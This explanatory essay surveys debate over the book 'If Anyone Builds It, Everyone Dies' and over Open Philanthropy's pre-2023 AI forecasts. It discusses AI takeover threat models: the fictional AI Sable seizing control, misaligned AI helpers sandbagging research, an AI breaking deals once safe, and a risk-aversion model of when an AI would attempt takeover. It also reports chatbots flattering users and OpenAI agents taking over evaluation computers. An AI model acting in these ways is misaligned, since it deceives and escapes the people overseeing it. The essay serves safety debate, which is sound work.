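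MacAskill's popular book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), came between the two positions. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Asterisk's review of the book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, reports that even effective altruists who shared his worldview objected to many of the book's details.

Even with his new method and much shorter timelines, MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. He later added that the figure depended on what exactly people meant. If effective altruists' estimates were low only because they relied on base rates, abandoning base rates should have moved his estimate much closer to Yudkowsky's.

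### What the book argues

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, it has three parts. The first makes the basic case that AI is dangerous, the second tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over, and the third calls for an international halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train an AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its motives the way programmers write ordinary software. Nobody fully understands what is going on inside the system, and many different motives could produce the same good behaviour. The book's online materials give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and observers who watched it paint could not tell which.

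The book compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. This gave them drives that usually had that effect, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex. Once people had the technology, they invented birth control and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI will similarly find new ways to satisfy whatever it wants as it becomes more capable, and they think the best way to satisfy most possible wants does not involve keeping humans around. An AI that was indifferent to people, rather than hostile, might still want their resources or want to stop them interfering.

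They also argue that developers cannot find and fix all these problems in advance. Some motives may appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built other AIs. Developers have to test an AI while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. If its behaviour changes at that point, people will not get a second attempt. They expect a superintelligence to win any conflict, probably with technology that humans did not know was possible, much as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825.

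The claim in the title is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and the authors repeatedly say that people can choose not to. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, adds that the authors do not ask readers to become as confident as they are. He thinks their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any, and that it would be a mistake for a newcomer to reach the same confidence after one short book on such a controversial subject. This is a substantial concession, because it means part of the case for near-certainty rests on experience that readers cannot examine.

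### Evolution and training

MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution helped explain training to lay readers but was a poor guide to how difficult alignment is. Developers try to make AI behave well in new situations, whereas no one designed animals to spread their genes in unfamiliar environments. Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can watch an AI in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can look inside it, at least to a limited extent. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, while evolution could only select among random variations. They can also train against a desire for power, which evolution strongly favoured.

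Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied at length, agreeing that developers have these tools but saying he thought they would be far from sufficient in a race to build superintelligence. He also said the argument does not depend on the analogy with evolution. He argued that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that happen to balance out in the training environment, and that current systems already show signs of this. In his view, companies mostly suppress the symptoms, so a safeguard that works in English may fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

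A LessWrong reader thought MacAskill had left out the premises that the book's argument depends on, namely that some of these problems are hard to notice, hard to correct, or invisible until late. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the book is not precise enough to deserve such a careful reading, and that few readers would have understood it that way. Another commenter argued that tests might miss the important cases, just as a simulation could not show how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person would not believe it was real.

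MacAskill's list shows that developers have far more control than evolution had, which weakens any direct inference from evolution to AI training. But it does not show that this control will extend to motives that matter only when an AI has options it never had in training, and MIRI has not shown that it won't. The most helpful evidence would be on whether corrections made to weaker systems still work in much stronger ones.

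### Learning from slightly weaker AI

MacAskill's second objection was that the book skips the most important period, when AI is close to human level. He thought people could use large amounts of AI labour in that period to study alignment, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. Humans would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with it on the next one, and so on. Progress would have to be gradual enough for people to complete each stage.

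Bensinger doubted that AI helpers would contribute much. He expected them to be stumped, to lead researchers confidently in the wrong direction, or to get visibly nowhere. Any clever enough to do better might realise that helping was not in their interest. He compared gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. The general's loyalty when he has ten soldiers is little evidence of what he will do when he has enough for a coup. Bensinger thought a gradual takeoff was better than an abrupt one only in the sense that falling off a 200-foot cliff is better than falling off a 2,000-foot one.

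MacAskill's sequence has a weakness that Soares had identified in optimistic arguments generally. If ten generations of AI must each align the next, and each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 per cent. The danger is smaller if people can notice and repair a failure at one stage before the next. This is why MacAskill cares so much about time, and why Bensinger denies that more time would be enough.

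Collier made a related point in *More Was Possible*, where she found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she conceded that her review had described their position too loosely, but she still thought their story made sense only if the first AGI differed radically from the systems before it. Bensinger replies that Sable's capabilities level off at around the human level, so the story describes a soft takeoff. That removes one form of sudden change, but the argument still depends on another, the moment when an AI first becomes able to succeed.

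### Deals with a misaligned AI

MacAskill also argued that an AI could have the wrong goals without causing a catastrophe. If it was risk-averse enough, it might prefer a guaranteed payment to a risky attempt to seize everything, and humans could make a deal with it.

Aversion to risk could make an AI less likely to attempt a takeover, as a simple model shows. Suppose an AI can either accept 1 per cent of the world's resources for certain or attempt a takeover that gives it everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it will attempt the takeover whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If it values them by their square root, the safe option is worth √0.01 = 0.1, so it will attempt the takeover only when *p* is above 10 per cent. With a fourth root, the threshold is about 32 per cent. Greater risk aversion raises the threshold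 further, but an AI that was certain to succeed would still attempt the takeover.

This is close to Bensinger's objection that risk aversion helps only while taking over is the riskier choice. Leaving humans in charge carries risks for the AI too, since they might build a less cautious rival. Bensinger also thought an AI would stop keeping its promises once it could break them safely. MacAskill responded to the worry that such deals might be impossible by saying that people should make sure they are possible. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he proposed training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions through which humans and AIs could make credible contracts.

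The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought Yudkowsky and Soares had no compelling explanation for why humans haven't eliminated monkeys when doing so might serve human aims better. Part of the answer may be that many people like monkeys. In that case, the example supports the reviewer's objection only if AI systems will value humans in a similar way, and the book denies that they will by default.

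### How far apart MacAskill and MIRI were

Some of the dispute came from misunderstanding. Bensinger had read the review as a call for governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. He listed several optimistic assumptions that this position would need, and wrote that it seemed hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all of them together. Shlegeris told him that he had misread MacAskill, who had called the risk of takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had thought this might be a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance, because he still partly thought of MacAskill as mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. MacAskill replied that even his first book, *Doing Good Better*, had treated preventing them as a top priority.

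MacAskill then set out his position more fully. He described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". He said he shared this broad outlook with Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Shlegeris, among others, though his own estimate was lower than theirs, in the 1 to 10 per cent range he had given on the podcast. He favoured trying many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow the acceleration in AI progress. He admitted he had worded a sentence about regulation badly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review did not convey how alarming he found the situation.

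He also worried about the effect of the book's message. The year before, he had talked to someone who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person assumed that AI safety meant stopping AI, which they thought would never happen. Alexander observes that MIRI and the more moderate camp each sincerely believe their position and also happen to think their own message is better publicity.

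The main remaining disagreement was about confidence. MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, though not useless. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would remain insufficient even with help from near-human AI, extra time and deals with misaligned systems. One commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the same work would be enough. Each question puts the burden of proof on the other side, but neither establishes a probability. Doubt about whether alignment will succeed justifies serious worry, but a probability of failure above 90 per cent needs a positive reason to expect failure.

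That demand for stronger evidence is the only part of MacAskill's case that resembles a prior. His objections about evolution, gradual progress and risk aversion all concern how developers train AI and what its motives might be. His estimate also depends on his forecast that once AI fully automates AI research, it will achieve three to five years of progress, at the recent rate, in one year. Others expect ten years' worth or more, which he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance. He suggested that this difference might explain much of why he is more optimistic than Shulman. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled does not show which forecast is right, because people were still doing the most important work.

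### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, another Oxford researcher, had raised similar objections earlier. Between 2018 and 2020 he examined the older arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in detail. He thought they relied heavily on the assumption that one very capable system would appear suddenly, before people had much experience with weaker ones. He also questioned the inference that an AI would probably have a disastrous goal because most possible goals would be disastrous. Most ways of assembling aircraft parts produce something that cannot fly, but engineers do not choose among them at random.

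The older arguments also tended to treat intelligence and goals as separate, as if developers would first build a powerful mind and then have to give it goals. In machine learning, the same training shapes both. Garfinkel thought this made it less likely that a system would become extremely capable while its goals stayed wildly wrong. He still supported work on AI safety, but he thought people had examined the arguments too little, considering how many careers and donations depended on them.

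The 2025 book partly answers this criticism, because it starts from training and no longer relies on picking a goal at random. But in its account, training ties behaviour to good motives only in the situations it covers, and MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about whether the lessons will generalise beyond those. Garfinkel reached a low estimate by examining a causal argument one step at a time, so Yudkowsky's explanation does not fit his scepticism well either.

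### Adelstein's 2.6 per cent

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, agreed with MacAskill's overall picture and attached numbers to it. He listed five ways the world might avoid a takeover, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
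| Ordinary training produces good enough motives | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He called even this level of risk insane and urged readers to consider working on alignment. He also put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of control in other ways at about 8 per cent.

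Adelstein knew of Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages and said he had accounted for the earlier failures. Harms doubted he had done so fully. The two alignment stages are an obvious place to check this, because if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than people thought. If better methods had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding instead of 70, the final figure would rise from 2.6 to 6 per cent.

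Harms also objected to counting a worldwide ban as a reason for optimism about building superintelligence, since the book's claim is about what happens if people build it. Without the first and fourth stages, which are mostly about AI not being built or being stopped, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 per cent. That is the fairer number to compare with the book's near-certainty, though it is still far below it. Harms added that the list omits other routes to disaster, including a single rogue AI among many well-behaved ones and a gradual loss of human power through competition. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi made a similar complaint about another reviewer, Nostream, who put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. He thought Nostream was treating any break in one particular chain of events as a return to safety.

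Adelstein wrote that taking the outside view on each step left considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms called this nonsense, because dividing the future into specific stages is already a kind of inside view. He imagined a forecaster who divides the next century into years and gives humanity what feels like a modest 99 per cent chance of surviving AI in each. The chance of surviving all hundred years would be 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, so the forecaster would conclude that AI will probably kill everyone.

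Adelstein also used more familiar outside views. He noted that AI experts had a median p(doom) of about 5 per cent, that superforecasters were usually below 1 per cent, and that past predictions of human extinction had all been wrong. But he added that some well-informed people gave much higher estimates, such as Shulman at 20 per cent and Alexander at about a third, and that even slight trust in them matters. If someone gives a 90 per cent chance that 1 per cent is the right estimate, an 8 per cent chance that zero is right and a 2 per cent chance that 30 per cent is right, their average estimate is 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Harms thought Adelstein's own standards should put him closer to Ord, who puts the risk at around 10 per cent.

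The two alignment stages lower Adelstein's figure the most, and he defended them with claims about training. He expected that rewarding good behaviour in many situations would usually produce good motives, and he found existing models friendly. He also argued that if ordinary training led to catastrophic motives, researchers should already have seen AI systems consider a takeover in their written reasoning. Harms replied that several chatbots had behaved badly or flattered their users, in one case because developers had trained that chatbot on users' approval. He thought current systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. OpenAI's agents later took over the computers running their evaluation, which makes Adelstein's reassurance less convincing, though those agents did not seek control of the world.

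### Robinson and the superforecasters

Zach Robinson relied much less on claims about how AI works. He ran the Centre for Effective Altruism and was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. In a series of Twitter posts, he thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety to a wide audience but said they were wrong to present doom as inevitable. He cited superforecasters and AI experts, who in 2022 had put the risk by 2100 at 0.4 to 3 per cent, and added that most people would not accept even a 0.3 per cent chance of their loved ones dying. He also thought certainty about doom left no room for the benefits of AI and drew attention away from other dangers, such as authoritarian power grabs.

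Many readers objected to Robinson that the book says doom is avoidable. Some defended him on this point, since the book does treat doom as close to inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Another reader answered his argument about benefits by saying that the choice is between getting them soon at high risk and getting them later at lower risk. Zvi dismissed the posts as arguments from modesty and respectability, and they made him trust Robinson less as an overseer of Anthropic.

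Robinson's two figures count only extinction, and they cover all possible futures, including ones in which nobody builds superintelligence. Someone could therefore accept both and still think that building superintelligence with present methods would be extremely dangerous.

Robinson also warned that the future is hard to predict, noting that forecasters' short-range accuracy did not correlate with their long-range forecasts. That undercuts his own appeal to superforecasters, which is the sort of deference Yudkowsky complains about. Examining the book's argument directly would have helped. It would not necessarily have brought Robinson close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, since MacAskill did examine the argument and stayed below 10 per cent.

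## The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past beliefs

MacAskill and Robinson were responding to a book about what AI will do. On 20 December 2025, three months after the book came out, Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum what effective altruists had believed about AI before 2023, and whether those beliefs had decided who got money. Several of the people he accused replied, including Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In mid-2026 a second argument began on LessWrong, about whether effective altruists are "outside view" people at all.

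### The accusation and the test

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said that people kept asking him privately what he thought of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about criticising it without giving anyone a chance to respond. He believed that Open Philanthropy and "Oxford EA" had expected AGI to take thirty years or more and had put the chance of "utter AI ruin" at 10 per cent or lower. He thought they had reached both conclusions by bad reasoning, let those conclusions control funding, and promoted them publicly at the expense of better ones. His examples were Cotra's report on timelines and Carlsmith's on risk. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the reports represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted a grant.

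Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not be impressed to hear that staff had discussed dissenting opinions or invited dissenters to give talks, and he would not accept public statements that conceded a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship interrupting the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10 per cent chance that the ship will sink within a week.

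The comparison assumes that the ship is sinking, which is what the two sides disagree about. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal objected that nobody can yet call these beliefs bad, because neither AGI nor ruin has happened. But people can check who believed what, and when, without settling whether the beliefs were bad.

### Oxford in 2017

Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford held up worst. MacAskill replied that Toby Ord was presumably a prime example of an "Oxford EA", and that in 2017 Ord's median estimate for AGI was 15 years away. MacAskill had looked into timelines that year, during what he called the "Great AI Timelines Scare". As he remembered it, a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing for five-year timelines, and DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also alarmed people. He admitted that he had been wrong about timelines,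 but asked readers not to treat his views as representative of everyone in Oxford.

Ord then shared forecasts he had collected in 2017, when he asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre directed by Nick Bostrom, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. They did not see one another's curves, and Bostrom did not take part. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, and one of the 2034s was Ord's own. The median of these is 2034, and removing any one person does not change it. Only two people expected AGI to take more than thirty years.

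These forecasts are some of the best evidence in the dispute because they are numerical, dated and independent. However, Ord selected the participants, and because the curves were private, they don't show what Oxford researchers were telling the public. One LessWrong commenter pointed to a report published the same year, which the institute had helped write for Finland's foreign ministry. It cited a survey in which the median AI expert expected human-level AI by 2040, then 23 years away, with a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence in the following thirty years. But these were other people's forecasts, and the report included a warning that the survey was small and possibly biased.

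Ord is a borderline case on ruin. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he put the danger from AI at 10 per cent. Yudkowsky described the view he was criticising as "<10%" in one sentence and "10% or lower" in another, so Ord's estimate fits only the second description.

When someone asked who "Oxford EA" was, Yudkowsky named MacAskill, and more broadly people who called themselves longtermists or combined Bostrom's ideas with those of the ethicist Peter Singer. The group's position in 2017 depends on who represents it. MacAskill had long timelines and argued from a very general prior, while Ord and his colleagues expected AGI in 17 years. The researchers at the institute also didn't control Open Philanthropy's money, so even if their forecasts correct Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, they don't address his complaint about the funder.

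### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky was largely right about timelines. A researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money, and who knew something of the funder's private views, agreed that anyone who had to assign the organisation a position in about 2020 would say a median timeline of thirty years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin, though he thought this left out a lot of detail. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

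Karnofsky pointed readers to what he had written in November 2021, which he said also reflected his thinking for several years before that. He did not claim to have had short timelines.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability, 2021 | Other estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | up to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 80–90% |

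By the time he replied to Yudkowsky, he thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. He accepted that this might mean he had held "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change had been. He added that few people had made equally specific forecasts that now looked better, and said Daniel Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one of their exchanges.

Karnofsky's view of the danger fits the accusation less well. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. Some commenters had found a longer version from December and mistakenly thought he had said this only after ChatGPT came out. Yudkowsky answered that it was another unhelpful thing to say on a sinking ship, especially if "takeover" included good outcomes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Karnofsky had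 used the word to mean something catastrophic. He found the lower limit helpful and the upper one oddly unhelpful. Karnofsky then confirmed that Habryka had described his view correctly for most of the period in question.

Karnofsky, who was in charge of the funding, had publicly rejected the low estimates that Yudkowsky attributed to the organisation before ChatGPT was released. That meets the wording of Yudkowsky's test, but only narrowly, because Karnofsky's range of 10 to 90 per cent mostly expressed a refusal to be confident and he published it three months before the cut-off. Buck Shlegeris, an outsider who knew the staff, wrote that he had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time. He believed that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI-risk grants had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did.

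Karnofsky also said that if he gave a similar range now, its upper end would be lower, perhaps around 50 per cent. Yudkowsky treats long timelines and low estimates of ruin as two results of the same bad reasoning, but Karnofsky's expected date moved about thirty years earlier while his view of the danger became, if anything, milder.

### The timelines people kept to themselves

Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked everyone to keep this confidential. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy had greatly influenced what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled at the time. He could not name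 anyone or give details because he had promised confidentiality.

A reader wished that people in this position would publish hashes of their beliefs. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text itself. If the author releases the text later, anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash appeared. Nobody at the talk seems to have published one, so outsiders have only one person's memory of the talk.

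If the account is accurate, it supports both sides. People with short timelines were close to the funder, which is part of the evidence Yudkowsky had asked for. But they kept quiet, so the public heard mainly about 2050, which was part of his complaint. The account also suggests a cause unrelated to base rates. These advisers apparently reached short timelines without needing a better forecasting method, and withheld their conclusion because they worried about what others would do with it.

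Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, has given a different reason why Open Philanthropy said little publicly. He argues that public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the work, and that most of the progress comes from people who spend years working behind the scenes, many of whom had read about AI risk long before. This defends Open Philanthropy's priorities, but Yudkowsky's complaint was about the public statements it did make.

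### Whether the beliefs controlled the money

Shlegeris believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had targeted futures with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures of thirty years and 10 per cent. By his account, many staff thought that extra work would make the most difference if timelines were short and misalignment likely, so they focused on those cases even if they expected AI later, such as in 2050, or thought misalignment unlikely.

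In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving within about 15 years. If a funder shares that estimate, and a grant does ten times as much good if AI arrives that early (a figure invented for this example), the early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected benefit and all later cases contribute 0.85. Nearly two-thirds of the expected benefit then comes from a possibility the funder thinks unlikely. Moving the median forecast from 2050 to 2040 would therefore change the grants much less than the ten-year shift suggests.

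As evidence, Shlegeris cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky gave AGI more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. Karnofsky had written that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority. Karnofsky himself replied that he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to hedge against losses, but does not need a full forecast of its price.

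Karnofsky also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some thought a grantmaker should hand out as much money as it could. Nobody in the discussion tested this view against actual grants, and Karnofsky was judging his own record. But if he is right, Yudkowsky could be correct about the forecasts and still wrong about the harm they did.

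Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but that it would like some papers just in case, it gets papers that do more harm than good. He attributed this both to which researchers the funder selects and to what the rest understand about where their money comes from, without estimating how much each contributed. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy had helped people take MIRI seriously. He thought nothing changed until ChatGPT appeared, and that the funder's influence was strongly negative after that.

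The researcher from the funded centre remembered things differently. He had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and they declined to answer because they did not want grantees adapting to their views. This frustrated him, and he argued with them about it. Still, he conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. The refusal also seems at odds with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him which premises MIRI should address, although different employees may have behaved differently.

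According to a commenter, Open Philanthropy had written that it could have justified any grant to MIRI from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure partly because of what a larger one would signal. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics advised Open Philanthropy to keep its distance from MIRI. If the account of the grant is right, concern about appearances cost MIRI up to $1 million. That supports Yudkowsky's picture of an institution worried about its reputation better than anything in Cotra's or Carlsmith's reports does, because it describes a funding decision.

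### A prize contest and the superforecasters

Yudkowsky's other example was a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid for essays that might change its mind about AI. He wrote that it had predictably given all the money to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, though the staff later changed their minds in the other direction. One entry argued from the observation that market interest rates did not reflect the possibility of transformative AI, which amounts to deferring to investors. In a comment on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader inferred from the winners that Open Philanthropy must now be less worried. Someone replied that it shouldn't be treated as having a single view.

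The winners do all seem to lean the same way, as Yudkowsky said, but one can't tell whether the judges did too without seeing the losing entries. A defender of Open Philanthropy added that another organisation, which later collapsed, had started the contest, and that Open Philanthropy hadn't seemed excited by the results.

Yudkowsky extended the charge to superforecasters, suggesting that they had guessed what kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy secretly wanted. A commenter pointed out that the superforecasters had been much more sceptical of AI than Open Philanthropy was. Cotra had forecast $1 billion training runs by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. People trying to please the funder should have given figures closer to Cotra's. Open Philanthropy has said that it did not specifically fund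 the 2022 tournament, though in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later research.

Yudkowsky partly conceded. He accepted that the average superforecaster was worse at forecasting AI than he had thought, and that their bad forecasts had been more honest. He wondered whether they had failed to distinguish the usually sound rule that nothing ever happens from the claim that AGI in particular never happens. The complaint about outside views seems to fit the superforecasters, but he had set out to criticise Open Philanthropy, whose forecasts were more accurate than theirs.

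Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, had used its money to commission separate forecasts of AI progress, which were also far too low. He had hired some forecasters who specialised in AI as a check, and they were surprised too. By his account, almost everyone underestimated progress on MATH, the set of competition problems that the tournament had also used. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on.

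### Could they have known better?

Yudkowsky called the funder's beliefs "invalidly arrived-at", so it matters whether a better method was available. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, agreed that effective altruists' beliefs had differed from Yudkowsky's in roughly the way Yudkowsky described. But he saw the Cotra and Carlsmith reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, which let others argue with each step. He wondered what standard anyone could use to call the reports bad when nobody knew the right answers. Yudkowsky replied that Cotra and Carlsmith had been earnest but that this was not enough. He wrote that it is difficult to keep one's beliefs from being influenced by what pleases funders and friends, and that Open Philanthropy had not realised how difficult.

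At about the time Cotra's spreadsheet came out, Kokotajlo changed each input to the value he thought most likely and got a median of roughly 2030. He urged everyone to derive their timelines from some variant of her model. He compared it to a climate model, and compared the alternatives to extending a line of past temperatures or polling people with loosely relevant credentials. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people must be starting with an intuition and then choosing the parameters. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think.

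Yudkowsky's objection is a strong reason not to trust the method's output, but it also weakens his own diagnosis. Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same method and got answers twenty years apart, about the size of the gap Yudkowsky was trying to explain. The choice between an inside and an outside view therefore does not explain their disagreement.

Two other commenters disagreed about how much a weak argument should change someone's forecast. One called Cotra's approach the best available argument about timelines, if slightly crazy. The other replied that crazy arguments exist for every possible date. On this view, a good argument for AGI in 2050 is evidence for that date because such arguments should be more common if AGI is coming then. A crazy argument for 2050 is almost as likely to turn up if AGI is coming in 2035, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the forecast should barely change.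 The first commenter explained that he had used "crazy" loosely. He gave the approach a moderate chance of being broadly the right framework, and thought that when people know very little, even a rough first estimate can reasonably change their minds a great deal.

The same researcher who had described the funder's position in 2020 thought the record looked good. Between 2016 and 2020, most people believed AGI was very distant, and few arguments about its date had any connection to evidence, yet Open Philanthropy concluded that there was a real chance of AGI within two decades and spent heavily on it. Another commenter added that many effective altruists had longer timelines than Cotra in 2020, so her report pushed them in the right direction. MIRI had also written at one point that its researchers had no consensus on timelines and collectively gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not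 arriving by, for example, 2035.

### Yudkowsky's own dates

The objection that got the longest reply was about Yudkowsky's record. In 2017 he bet Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that simply scaling up ChatGPT would probably not produce AGI, and that things would take surprisingly long from there. He added that parents conceiving a child that day might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in about September 2028. A LessWrong commenter took the bet and the kindergarten remark together to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. The commenter acknowledged that both were partly jokes, but did not think people should avoid having their forecasts scored by joking while others published a hundred pages.

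To compare this with Cotra's forecast, the commenter guessed that her 2050 date for transformative AI would have meant about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. He thought Yudkowsky's date would prove better if such an AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra's if it came later. The cut-off depends on how error is measured. Counting from 2020, the two dates were about 9 and 36 years away. Their simple average gives a cut-off of 2042 or 2043. If being wrong by a factor of two is equally bad in either direction, the cut-off is √(9 × 36) = 18 years away, or 2038. The commenter gave such an AI a 55 per cent chance of arriving by 2037, so he considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead. The forecasts that followed METR's report in November 2026 would put Yudkowsky further ahead.

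Yudkowsky replied that admitting ignorance is better than making a string of false claims. He wrote that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines, which he compared to exchanging astrological signs. The commenter did not think this described what Yudkowsky had done, since Yudkowsky had argued hard against 2050 but had challenged very early dates only with the kindergarten remark. The commenter also thought that calling people fools for believing in 2050 would be unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it will not arrive after that year.

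The commenter is right that Yudkowsky took a position, but a joke and a bet are poor evidence of exactly what it was, and neither includes reasoning that others could check. Matthew Barnett, who still did not expect the kind of AI Cotra defined until about 2045, thought her forecast had not yet failed.

### The 2026 argument over "outside view" people

The mid-2026 discussion of why the two communities had turned out so differently took place under Wei Dai's shortform, a page for brief posts on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had described some leading effective altruists as people who favoured modesty and the outside view. Wei Dai answered with two counterexamples. First, he had himself used an outside view against Carl Shulman, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in a 2013 post, without persuading any of them. Second, one of the supposedly modest people had become research director of a hedge fund that took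 on three- to fourfold leverage and, in Wei Dai's words, "blew up".

Other commenters disputed how badly the fund had done. Whatever its results, someone who borrows heavily to bet on AI thinks the market is wrong and is not deferring to other investors.

Wei Dai also noticed that Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, had just offered nearly the opposite explanation. Pace thought effective altruists were overconfident, so sure of having found the most important cause that they manage what outsiders hear, for example by agreeing among themselves what to tell journalists. People can be modest about facts and arrogant about priorities, so both men could be right. But if humility and overconfidence can each explain the same low estimates, neither explanation rules out many possibilities.

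Yudkowsky replied with a story about the fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner. At their first meeting, Aschenbrenner had asked why Yudkowsky did not shift his estimate at all towards those of the many intelligent people who expected AI later. Yudkowsky told him that he did not consider those people his epistemic peers, and the conversation ended. Yudkowsky concluded that Open Philanthropy had tolerated disagreement about when AI would arrive but not a refusal to defer, and he doubted that it would have hired an intern who gave his answer. He did not name anyone it had turned away for that reason.

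The two men disagreed about who counted as a peer, and a policy of modesty doesn't settle that question. The story also supports Yudkowsky's explanation fairly well. In 2021, as one of Carlsmith's reviewers, Aschenbrenner gave only a 25 per cent chance that advanced AI systems would be feasible by 2070. A few years later he was forecasting AGI by 2027. If he gave the first estimate out of deference, no longer deferring may have helped him reach the second. But AI also improved a lot in those years, and many people who had never deferred to Open Philanthropy changed their forecasts too.

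Muehlhauser's views are harder for Yudkowsky to explain. Yudkowsky called him someone who really is modest, but Muehlhauser's inside view has long been close to MIRI's, so sincere modesty evidently did not lead him to a mild view of the danger.

Yudkowsky suspected that Wei Dai was asking whether he sorted people into "effective altruists" and "rationalists" after seeing how they turned out. He insisted that the difference had been easy to see early on. He may well have noticed it then, but others can't verify that without predictions recorded at the time.

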